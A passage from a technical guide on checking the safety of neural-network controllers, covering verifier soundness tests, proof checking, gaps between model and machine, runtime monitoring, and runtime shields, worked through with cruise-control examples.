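Vibecheck, the second-place tool, has no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. In the main part of the competition, it produced 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples and scored 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN.

Vibecheck's results on two benchmarks are strong evidence that it is sound. It answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly, where the correct answers are known, and gave no wrong answers on SoundnessBench, where it found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 properties. On the other benchmarks, having no known errors means only that its counterexamples passed the check and that no other verifier found a counterexample to a property it had reported as proved. Vibecheck never proved more properties than α,β-CROWN on any main-track benchmark,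 which suggests that α,β-CROWN proved most of the same properties.

Many of the benchmarks date from earlier years, so any team could test its tool on them during development. Anyone using Vibecheck or any other verifier on a new type of controller still has to test it on that type.

### Tests that a user can run

A simple test is to submit a claim that is false by design. In the cruise control task, the claim could be that a controller that always brakes fully avoids a collision from a closing speed of 50 m/s and any starting gap from 12.49 to 60 m. The car needs more than 12.5 m to stop in time, so starts in the lowest centimetre of that range lead to a collision within 0.5 seconds. These starts make up only 0.02% of the initial set, so 1,000 random runs would miss them about four times out of five. A sound verifier must return "violated" or "unknown" for a horizon of five steps or more.

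Another such claim can test whether the verifier checks the motion between readings. The car in the earlier example, which brakes fully from a gap of 0.1 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, collides between two readings that both show a positive gap. If a verifier returns "verified" for this step, it checks only the readings. In tests like these, the user should switch off any initial search for counterexamples so that the verifier has to attempt a proof.

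Both examples use a constant action, so they test how the verifier handles the equations of motion but barely test its analysis of the network. SAT ReLU tests the network analysis. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated Boolean formulas, half of which are satisfiable, and turned each into a network that has a violation exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The correct result is therefore a violation for 50 of the 100 networks, and a verifier that reports any of these 50 as verified has produced a false proof.

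Users whose controllers contain other kinds of layers can train their own networks with hidden counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. These networks should use the same layers and settings as the real controller, because the pooling bug appeared only when the window moved in certain ways. Users should also update the attacks they use to filter the counterexamples. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances in a new version of SoundnessBench, so those instances no longer tested its proofs.

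A more sensitive test compares the verifier's bounds with simulated values. ACT does this automatically for networks by checking whether sampled runs stay within the computed bounds. The same test works for closed loops if the verifier can output the box it computes for each step. Every simulated state must lie in the box for its step, and a state clearly outside reveals an error even if the trajectory is safe.

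The earlier box has gaps of 50 to 51 m, closing speeds of 19 to 20 m/s and braking at 50 m/s². If a bug made the verifier ignore the effect of braking on the gap, the verifier would compute gaps of 48 to 49.1 m at the next reading. A car that starts with a gap of 51 m and a closing speed of 19 m/s actually reaches a gap of 49.35 m, which is outside that range. One simulated run from that corner would expose the bug, even though the car never comes close to a collision.

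A second verifier is useful if it shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all build on auto_LiRPA, so agreement among them would not rule out an error in that library. Several tools also use the same solver, Gurobi. Users should check which libraries and solvers each tool depends on before treating a second proof as independent.

To look for differences caused by rounding, the user can run the same states through the deployed controller and the version that the verifier analysed. The test should use the real hardware, precision and batch size. Untested states may produce larger differences, so the largest one found is not a guaranteed bound, but a large difference shows that the deployed controller does not match the one in the proof.

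The user should repeat these tests after every update and record the verifier's version with each proof. When developers fix a bug, the user can then find which certificates to recompute. For the auto_LiRPA bug, those would be the certificates for networks with the affected pooling layers.

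## Check the proof and the model behind a certificate

Tests can expose an unsound verifier, but a verifier that passes them can still give a false proof for another controller. Some verifiers therefore output a proof with each result, and a separate program, called a proof checker, checks it. The checker does not have to find the proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) reports that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, while the paper's own checker has about 800.

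A correct proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine. If the real brakes respond later than the model assumes, or the real sensors are less accurate, the machine can be unsafe even though the proof is correct. A proof checker cannot detect this mismatch, so someone has to compare the model with the machine.

### What a proof contains

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the structure. The example comes, slightly simplified, from Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The network computes

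b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = max(0, b₁)

b₂ = −2f₁, y = max(0, b₂)

The claim is that the output y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A person can see that y is always 0 because b₂ is never positive. A verifier instead starts from the assumption that some input gives an output in that range and derives a contradiction.

A ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes the state of each ReLU, only linear equations remain. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases until it finds a contradiction in each one.

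| Case | Added constraints | Equation the verifier derives | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0, f₁ = 0 | −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0 | The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First active, second inactive | f₁ = b₁, y = 0 | None needed | y must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active | f₁ = b₁, b₂ ≥ 0 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0 | The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

The equation in the last row is a weighted sum of three others:

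−2 · (x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + 1 · (−2f₁ − b₂) − 2 · (b₁ − f₁) = 0

The proof for this case needs to contain only the multipliers −2, 1 and −2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The checker then works through the cases:

1. It confirms that the equations at the start of the proof match the network and the property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the new cases cover both states of the ReLU.
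3. At the end of each branch, it forms the weighted sum and confirms that the result can never be zero.

None of this requires a search. The second step detects a verifier that skips even one case, whereas Zhou and colleagues' benchmark could reveal only much larger faults.

Proofs for larger networks also contain intermediate results. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The verifier records the rule it used to derive each of these results, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

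### Proof checking in practice

Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Marabou reported 113 of 180 claims as proved. Writing out the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it.

The proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases, and the checker rejected 77 of them, in 16 proofs. Isac and colleagues passed the rejected cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. This confirmed all 113 claims, but Marabou's own proofs were complete for only 97. Anyone reporting a verification count based on checked proofs should state which of these two numbers they use.

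The 5.7% figure probably understates how much proof production slows Marabou. Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the figure leaves out any slowdown from doing so. They left on the preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the proof begins, and the checker would not detect an error there. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features.

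Proofs of this kind are typically trees of cases (*PICID*, 2025). Duong and colleagues, who also develop NeuralSAT, designed a proof format that does not depend on the verifier and extended two verifiers to write proofs in it. They tested their checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which had several thousand neurons and millions of parameters.

Proof size limits how far proof checking can go. Each split adds a case, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. We can't expect a better format to solve this for every network. Isac and colleagues point out that a way to write short proofs for every true claim would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. A verifier can save space by leaving out details, but the checker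 then has to work them out, which makes it more complicated and harder to trust.

### Proving the checker correct

A checker can contain bugs too, and Marabou's original one uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker's developers first proved parts of it correct, and by 2025 they had fully proved that any certificate it accepts is valid.

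Exact arithmetic is slower than rounded arithmetic because its fractions can become very long. But *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one case exactly grows only in proportion to the size of the equations and the length of their fractions.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines, runs and verifies networks in the theorem prover Lean, so the network in the proof and the network that produces the actions share one definition. This matters because separate tools can differ in how they order the inputs, scale them or round the results. TorchLean can also check certificates from CROWN-style bound propagation. When it runs a network on a graphics processor, however, it calls code outside Lean, which users have to trust separately. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*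 (2026) extends theorem proving from the network to the whole closed loop.

A user with a proved checker still has to trust the theorem prover, the compiler, the hardware, the program that turns the network file and the property into equations, and any preprocessing outside the proof. The proofs from Marabou and from Duong and colleagues' tools cover a single decision by the network, so a reachability result for a closed loop also depends on the code that calculates the physical motion.

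### How the model can differ from the machine

Ignoring the time between readings, as immrax does, can make an unsafe controller look safe. Suppose a cruise controller sets a = −25v, where v is the closing speed, and the car starts 5 m behind the lead car, closing at 1 m/s. If the controller reacted continuously, the closing speed would fall smoothly to zero and the gap would stay above 4.96 m.

With one reading every 0.1 seconds, the same rule overcorrects. Each step multiplies the relative velocity by 1 − 0.1 · 25 = −1.5, so the velocity changes sign and grows in magnitude until the acceleration reaches its limit of 100 m/s². The car then alternates between closing on the lead car at 5.06 m/s and moving away from it at 4.94 m/s. The gap shrinks by about 6 mm per step, and the cars collide after about 78 seconds.

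**Discretised motion.** Sasaki and colleagues define all the competition's benchmarks in continuous time. For discrete-time versions, they use the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change is constant during each step. In the cruise control task, this gives p′ = p + 0.1v and omits the term 0.005a.

The Euler version can underestimate or overestimate the gap. Suppose a car is 10 m behind the lead car and closing at 40 m/s when it brakes fully. In the real motion it stops closing with 2 m to spare, but in the Euler version the gap falls to zero. If a car is instead 0.4 m behind, matches the lead car's speed and accelerates at 100 m/s², it collides within the step in the real motion, while the Euler gap stays at 0.4 m. A proof for the Euler version therefore applies to the real motion only if the verifier adds a bound on the error.

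**Learned dynamics.** When nobody has equations of motion, developers can train a second neural network to predict the next state. Wu and colleagues' proofs are for models of this kind. Suppose the prediction is wrong by at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. After k steps, the total error can be as large as

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

An error of 1 cm per step can grow to 50 cm after 50 steps if L = 1, and to 11.6 m if L = 1.1. The verifier can account for this by widening each computed box by ε, but developers usually estimate ε by comparing predictions with recorded data, and the actual error may exceed the largest one recorded.

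A proof covers only the disturbances included in its model, and those may be tiny. The unicycle benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues adds an error of at most 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. This error would shift the car by only 0.005 distance units over the 10-second run, even if it always pushed in the same direction and the controller never responded.

Kresse and colleagues' model includes no disturbance, and its lead car always drives at constant speed. Under that assumption, a car closing at 140 m/s needs 98 m to avoid a collision. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the available relative braking falls from 100 to 92 m/s² and the car needs 106.5 m. A car that starts 100 m behind then cannot avoid a collision, although that start counts as safe in the model.

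**Sensor error.** Most of these proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state. Suppose the gap is 10 m and the car is closing at 40 m/s, but the sensor reports 12.5 m. The controller may coast for one step, because according to the sensor this would leave 8.5 m and full braking takes 8 m. The real gap after coasting is 6 m, so the car collides. To cover sensor error, the verifier has to check every action the controller could choose for any reading the sensor might give.

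### An audit of one soundness theorem

According to the soundness theorem of Kresse and colleagues, a controller that their repair program returns as certified is safe up to the stated horizon. They list eight assumptions about the program for this theorem, but its proof uses only four. The other four support separate theorems that the program finishes and that it finds a repair under certain conditions.

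| Assumption | Used to prove soundness? |
|---|---|
| 1. The computed boxes contain every possible next state and all motion between readings | Yes |
| 2. The program reports every box that could reach the unsafe set or the known losing set | Yes |
| 3. After any change, the program recomputes every step that the change could affect | Yes |
| 4. Every box that the program tries to repair has really failed the safety check | No |
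| 5. The search for repairs uses the same safety check as the verifier | No |
| 6. Every subroutine finishes and returns a valid kind of result | No |
| 7. Each calculation returns a finite number of boxes | No |
| 8. A run ends when the system reaches its goal | Yes |

An auditor should therefore start with assumptions 1, 2, 3 and 8. If any other assumption fails, the program may miss a repair or never finish, but the soundness argument still holds for any certificate it returns.

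The first assumption depends on the bounds for the motion between readings. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they first derived these bounds with help from generative AI tools. They reviewed all AI-assisted work, and at least one author independently verified the technical information the tools provided. The paper includes the derivations, so readers can check them themselves.

The bound for the car that steers between obstacles is the simplest. The car's x and y positions cannot change faster than its speed, so in h seconds each changes by at most h times the highest speed in that period. The verifier first divides each one-second step into ten parts and widens the box on every side by this distance, which is about 0.1 m for a car at 1 m/s. If the widened box touches an obstacle, the verifier tries again with 100 parts and a margin of about 1 cm.

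The cruise control bound uses the exact formula for the gap, and the docking bound adds a margin for the largest possible movement away from the middle of each time segment. All three derivations are valid, but the code could still contain an error, so an auditor should also compare the computed boxes with simulated runs.

An auditor can test the second assumption by submitting a controller with a known collision. The third assumption matters because the program changes the controller during verification and keeps earlier results that it treats as unaffected. The program certifies a docking controller only after a complete pass without repairs. Users can get the same assurance for the other tasks by running the verifier from the beginning on the finished controller.

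The eighth assumption leaves a small gap in the car task. The goal is any position with x of at least 6 m, but the second obstacle extends to x = 6.1 m and covers y from −1 to 5.9 m. Suppose the car passes above the obstacle and is at x = 6.02 m and y = 5.95 m when its position is read, heading steeply downwards. The verifier treats the run as finished, although the car is about to hit the obstacle's corner. This would be rare, because the overlap is 10 cm wide and the car moves about 1 m per step, but the certificate does not rule it out. Placing the goal beyond 6.1 m would remove the overlap.

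The list does not cover whether the model matches the machine. The theorem assumes exact equations of motion, an exact state at each reading and actions that take effect immediately. The controller's circuit receives each measurement as a 12-bit number, which allows 4,096 values. If these were spread evenly over the 205 m range of gaps in the cruise control grid, each would cover about 5 cm. The controller's cell boundaries must therefore be the same in the proof as in the circuit after rounding.

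The circuit adds almost no delay, since it takes nine clock cycles at 100 MHz, or 90 nanoseconds. Brakes respond more slowly. When a car is 10 m behind the lead car and closing at 40 m/s, it has 2 m to spare, and a braking delay of 0.05 seconds uses up all of it.

### Checking the model at run time

Some mismatches appear only when the system is in use, so developers can add a program that compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives such checks from a model in differential dynamic logic and proves that the checks match the model. One kind tests whether the observed motion was possible under the model, and another tests whether the controller's action was allowed. Teuber and colleagues use ModelPlex to turn a control envelope into the formula for their network verifier.

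In the cruise control task, the model predicts a relative velocity of v + 0.1a at the next reading. If the velocity sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m/s, the errors in two successive readings can add up to a difference of 0.2 m/s from the prediction even when the model is right, so the program should raise an alarm only above that. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the true velocity differs from the prediction by 0.8 m/s after one step. The measured difference is at least 0.6 m/s, which triggers the alarm.

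In the worst case, sensor errors can hide a true difference of 0.4 m/s per step, so the runtime check can miss a lead car braking at up to 4 m/s². The safety proof therefore has to allow for braking up to that limit, while the runtime check covers anything stronger. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, allowing for this braking raises the required gap from 8 m to 8.33 m.

The alarm also comes after the model has failed. In the earlier example, where the car starts 100 m back and closes at 140 m/s, the program would detect the lead car's braking after 0.1 seconds. By then the car would already be braking fully and could do nothing more to avoid the collision. For the alarm to be useful, the proof must leave enough room for the largest deviation that can occur before the alarm sounds, and for a fallback action that is still safe while the deviation continues.

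## Add a runtime shield

A runtime check on the model raises an alarm only after the model has failed. A shield acts earlier, because it tests every action before the machine carries it out. At each control step:

1. The learned controller reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The shield computes the motion that this action would cause and the states it could lead to by the next reading.
3. It tests whether the motion avoids the unsafe set, and whether the system could still stay safe from every one of those states.
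4. If so, it passes the action on. If not, it sends a replacement.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls this a post-shield, because it acts after the controller has chosen an action. A pre-shield instead gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. The developer of a post-shield also has to choose the replacement action, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learned controller rates highest.

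### Why the shield works

The third step requires a controlled invariant set. Every state in such a set has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set and away from the unsafe set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes these sets as the states from which a system can satisfy its constraints for all future time. Unlike the invariant sets in earlier proofs, which were tied to a particular controller, a controlled invariant set requires only that a suitable action exists.

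Let C be such a set. The shield permits an action in state x if every possible next state lies in C and the motion on the way avoids the unsafe set. The safety proof is by induction:

- **Start:** the first state x₀ lies in C.
- **Step:** if xₖ lies in C, at least one permitted action exists. The shield either passes a permitted action or substitutes one, so the motion until the next reading is safe and xₖ₊₁ lies in C.

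The proof makes no assumption about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller is untrained or sabotaged. Teuber and colleagues' method uses a similar argument, but a verifier has to check the network in every state of the set beforehand. A shield checks only the current state, but it has to do so at every step while the machine runs.

A larger set C lets the shield permit more actions. Ye and colleagues compute an inner and an outer approximation of the largest possible set. Only the inner one is suitable for a shield, because the outer one may contain states from which no action is safe. With the largest set, the shield never overrides a controller that is already safe on its own. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this property maximal permissiveness. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each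 action leads to possible next states with given probabilities.)

### A controller that never brakes

For cruise control, C consists of the states from which full braking still avoids a collision, so full braking can be the backup controller. Suppose the learned controller is useless and outputs coasting at every step. The car starts 100.5 m behind the lead car, closing at 120 m/s.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap after coasting (m) | Gap needed after coasting (m) | Action sent |
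|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.5 | 120 | 88.5 | 72 | coasting |
| 0.1 | 88.5 | 120 | 76.5 | 72 | coasting |
| 0.2 | 76.5 | 120 | 64.5 | 72 | full braking |
| 0.9 | 17 | 50 | 12 | 12.5 | full braking |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.5 | 8 | coasting |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 40 | 4.5 | 8 | full braking |
| 1.4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | full braking |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | coasting |

The shield brakes at every step not shown in the table. From 1.5 seconds on, the car stays half a metre behind the lead car. This satisfies the safety claim, though no passenger would accept such a small gap. The shield only keeps the car out of the stated unsafe set, so it would brake fully even with another car close behind.

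The shield has to check the motion between readings as well as the next state. Suppose the gap is 0.205 m, the car is closing at 5 m/s and the controller proposes braking at 60 m/s². At the next reading, the gap is 5 mm and the cars are separating at 1 m/s, which is a state in C. But the cars touched before that reading, because the gap reached −3 mm after 0.083 seconds.

### Shield designs

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the **Simplex** architecture in the 1990s, and *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) names it as one of the ideas behind shielding. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. A switch gives control to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the region from which that controller can keep it safe. Most shields replace single actions, but a Simplex system can leave the simple controller in control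 for longer. The developer then needs a rule for switching back, or control may alternate rapidly between the two.

**Safety games.** A program can compute the set C by treating control as a game against the surroundings. It starts with all states outside the unsafe set and repeatedly removes each state where every available action could lead outside the remaining set. When no more states can be removed, the remaining states form C.

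Suppose a car moves along a road divided into cells. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The vehicle ahead either stands still or moves one cell forward. At speed 3, the car must move at least two cells, so the program removes distances of 1 and 2 in the first round. From a distance of 3, the car could slow to speed 2 and end up at a distance of 1, a state also removed in the first round because the car would have to move at least one more cell. The program therefore removes a distance of 3 in the second round. It keeps a distance of 4, because the car can still stop in time.

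Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields of this kind for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The method requires a finite model of everything that matters for safety. Goodall and Belardinelli note that developers often build this model from pessimistic assumptions, which limits the method to known environments or simple safety rules.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) derives the backup controller from the learned one. The method searches for a simple program that imitates the network, and heavily penalizes entering the unsafe set. A solver then looks for an invariant set for the program. If the solver fails, the method uses the counterexample to search for a better program.

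One example is a pendulum that must stay within 90° of upright in any run that starts within 20°. The method found a backup controller that computes the action as −12.05 times the angle plus −5.87 times the angular velocity. This formula need not perform as well as the network, because the network stays in control as long as its action would keep the pendulum in the invariant set. In the simulations, the formula never took over. The safety proof covers the formula and the shield, but not the network on its own.

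**Simulating the backup controller.** If computing a large invariant set is infeasible, the shield can simulate what would happen if it accepted the proposed action and used the backup controller from then on. It allows the action if the simulation safely reaches a small set known to be invariant. Otherwise it continues with the last backup plan that passed this test, which is still valid if the model is correct. With disturbances, the shield has to compute sets of reachable states instead of a single trajectory.

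For cruise control, the simulation can stop once the cars are no longer getting closer. At a closing speed of 200 m/s, it needs one step for the proposed action and at most 20 steps of full braking, if the action does not raise the closing speed. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly assume in their theorems that every excessive risk shows up within some finite number of steps.

A shield that doesn't look far enough ahead can miss a danger. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where a program chooses one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more reward but carries a risk that appears late. The trained controller had an accident in 40.1% of runs when the shield looked 6 to 75 steps ahead, and in 0.0% when it looked 100 steps ahead.

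**Verification-guided shields.** A shield wastes computing time where the controller is already safe, so *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) turns it off there. The method first uses sampling to find regions where the controller appears safe, then uses the verifier Marabou to try to prove it. The shield stays on everywhere else. In one task this left about 60,000 unproved regions per controller, which were merged into larger ones to make the lookup faster. The merged regions may contain some safe states where the shield runs unnecessarily, but this does not affect safety.

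In this task, a shield that was always active made the controllers 31 to 40 times slower. The verification-guided shield was active for 29% to 45% of steps and made them 13 to 22 times slower. In a second task, robot navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification to save time, so the guarantee for that task is only statistical.

This design depends on the verifier as well as the shield. A false proof would switch the shield off where the controller is unsafe. The verifier must also prove the same condition that the shield enforces. If it proved only that the next step avoids a collision, the controller could enter the losing set while the shield was off.

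| Design | What the developer needs | What happens at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A proved backup controller and the region where it is safe | The switch checks whether the system is about to leave the region |
| Safety game | A finite model of the system and its surroundings | The shield looks up the permitted actions |
| Distilled program | Equations of motion and a program with a proved invariant set | The shield predicts the next state and checks that it is in the set |
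| Simulated backup | A fast model, a backup controller and a small invariant set | The shield simulates the action followed by the backup controller |
| Verification-guided | A shield and a sound network verifier | The program checks whether the state lies in a proved region and, if not, runs the shield |

Developers can also correct the dangerous actions before deployment, as Kresse and colleagues do with their repair program. The repaired circuit adds a stored correction in cells where the controller's action has to change, and zero elsewhere. This avoids a search at run time, but the developer has to find every necessary correction in advance.

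### When no action is safe

The induction proof fails if the system reaches a state with no permitted action. This cannot happen if the system starts in C and the model is correct. But the system may start outside C, or a disturbance stronger than the model allows may push it out. A shield that checks only for immediate danger may also permit an action that leads to a state where every action is forbidden.

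*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calls a shield realizable if any sequence of permitted choices can be continued with another permitted choice. Developers should prove this property before deployment, because testing a finite number of states is not enough when states are continuous.

The shield also needs a rule for when the proof's assumptions fail. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the shield then permits the actions with the lowest probability of an accident. This helps if the probabilities differ. But in the earlier example, where the car is 10 m behind the lead car and closing at 50 m/s, every action leads to a collision. The rule would therefore permit acceleration, even though full braking would more than halve the impact speed. A fallback rule should also account for the severity of an accident.

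### Limits on the probability of an accident

The shields above prevent every accident that is possible in the model, however unlikely, so they may block nearly every useful action if each carries a tiny risk. Probabilistic shields permit some risk, but limiting the risk of each step does not necessarily limit the total risk.

Heck and colleagues show this with a system that passes through three states. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of an accident. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. A common type of shield permits any action that raises the remaining risk by no more than a fixed factor, for example by doubling it. Each risky action raises it from 10% to 19%, so the shield permits both. The total risk is then

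1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

The total risk grows with the length of the run. If a shield allows a new 1% risk at each of 100 steps, the total can reach 63%.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk in every system without sometimes blocking a controller that meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and the system moves to state A or state B with equal probability. In each state, the controller can choose a safe action or an unsafe one that certainly causes an accident. A controller that chooses the unsafe action in only one state meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both always has an accident. In either state, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the other. To enforce the limit, it must therefore block the unsafe action in at least one state, even for a controller that chooses it only there and so meets the limit.

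One solution is to decide in advance which risks to permit. A program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then adds actions from recorded runs one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After each addition, it recomputes the highest total risk that any controller could cause and keeps the addition only if this risk is within the limit. In a drone delivery task with a 20% risk limit, the resulting shield permitted 65.6% of one controller's actions, compared with 20.7% for a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

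The program can also learn while the system is in use, but it may update the shield only between runs. In the example with A and B, a shield that updated itself during a run would permit the reckless action in whichever of the two the run happened to reach. Every run could then end in an accident, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total risk limit among the steps of a run. Their shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup controller is below that step's share. If the limit is 5% for a run of 500 steps, each step gets 0.01%. For a run without a time limit, the shares can shrink from 3.04% to 0.76%, 0.34% and so on, so that they never add up to more than 5%.

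Their theorem requires the shares to add up to no more than the limit, and the backup controller's own risk at the start to be below the limit. These conditions are not quite sufficient. Consider a run of two steps with a limit of 5%, or 2.5% per step. Every action at the first step has a 4.9% risk, so the shield substitutes the backup action, which has the same risk. At the second step the backup action is perfectly safe, but the controller proposes one with a 2.4% risk. This is within the step's share, so the shield permits it. The total risk is

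4.9% + 0.951 · 2.4% ≈ 7.2%

The guarantee holds if the shares and the backup controller's initial risk total no more than the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, which deducts the immediate risk at each step. In this example it would leave only about 0.1% for the second step, so the shield would block the 2.4% action.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

A probabilistic shield needs the probabilities of the possible next states, which developers often have to estimate from data. If they try an action 20 times in a state without an accident, a shield that uses the observed rate of zero will treat the action as perfectly safe. But the exact 95% binomial interval for the accident rate extends to 16.8%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on observed rates often missed the required safety level when data were limited.

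Their robust shield assumes the worst values within each probability's interval. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are correct, they divide the permitted 5% error among all possible transitions. With 1,000 transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. An outcome that never occurs in 10,000 trials then has an upper bound of 0.11%, compared with 0.04% for a single interval at 95% confidence. Collecting more data narrows the intervals and lets the shield permit more actions.

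The resulting guarantee combines 95% confidence in the model with a limit on the chance of an accident in each run. About one data set in twenty could produce a model that does not contain the true probabilities, and the limit is guaranteed only if the model contains them. If the limit is also 5%, the chance of an accident in a run, judged before anyone collects the data, is at most 5% + 95% · 5% = 9.75%. But all runs share the same model, so if it is wrong, the chance of an accident may exceed the limit in every run.

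Data alone also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the developer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. They collect data in a simulator, where they can try dangerous actions from any state without harm.

Some confidence statements weaken as the run gets longer. In one theorem, Goodall and Belardinelli allow a chance of error at each step and add up those chances over the whole run. If the chance is 0.1% per step, the confidence falls to 50% after 500 steps and to zero after 1,000. The data requirement is also severe. With a lookahead of 20 steps and a permitted error of 0.01%, the required number of visits to each state-action pair is proportional to (20/0.0001)², or 40 billion, times the number of states.

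Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the controller is still learning. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, their robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield can prevent learning, because the controller never collects the data that might show a blocked action to be safe. They therefore let the controller bypass the shield and take a random action at 5% of training steps. In a 100-step run, the chance of at least one such step is 99.4%, so safety isn't guaranteed during training.

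The word "robust" does not imply a confidence level either. Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one gives a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data, and it is not their default method.

For systems with continuous motion, the shield can add a safety margin for errors in the model. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) describes a cruise control system that must keep a car at least one second behind the lead car. The method compares a learned model with recorded data to find an error bound that should hold with 95% probability for 5 seconds. The shield kept the required distance throughout 30 simulated runs with this margin, but not without it. The guarantee covers only those 5 seconds and conditions like those in the recorded data, so a bound measured on a dry road would not apply on ice.

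### What can still go wrong

With a shield, the safety guarantee depends on the shield, its model and its backup controller rather than on the learned network. An error in any of these three can invalidate the guarantee even if the induction proof is correct.

Model errors matter especially because a shield may let the system come very close to the boundary of C. In the run with the controller that never brakes, the car is 8.5 m behind the lead car after 1.1 seconds and closing at 40 m/s. According to the model, full braking uses 8 m of that gap. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², full braking needs 8.7 m and the cars collide.

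The shield's computing time adds to the delay in the brakes, and both use up the same margin. For a total delay of d seconds in the shield and the brakes, the required gap while coasting at closing speed s is

s·d + s²/200

The shield should therefore predict the state in which its action will take effect and test the action from that state. The prototype shields of Heck and colleagues handled about 700 to 3,000 decisions per second, or roughly 1.4 to 0.3 milliseconds per decision. For a guarantee, the developer needs the longest possible decision time, not the average.

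A shield can also receive the wrong state. Pranger and Könighofer's tool requires the user to write a function that translates the system's measurements into the variables of the safety model. If this function swaps two variables or rounds a distance up, the shield may allow actions that are safe in the state it receives but unsafe in the system's actual state, and its proof would not reveal the mistake.

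Users can test a shield by submitting actions that it must replace. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 60 m/s, coasting would leave 14 m when the car needs 18 m, so a shield that allows coasting here is faulty. The earlier example with a gap of 0.205 m tests whether the shield checks the motion between readings. Users should also test the backup controller on its own from states near the boundary of C, because ordinary runs may rarely use it there.

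Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standard ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how a monitor and a switch can bound the behaviour of a complex function that engineers cannot certify by conventional means. When the monitor detects danger, the switch hands control to a recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft requires. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly, although it protects against errors by a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a terrain map, and takes control when waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable.

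## Measure what the shield does

A shield's safety proof holds for any controller, so with a shield, a well-trained network and the cruise controller that never brakes would both have zero unsafe trajectories. To show what the learned controller contributes, a tester has to report other figures as well.

| Figure | How to obtain it | What it measures |
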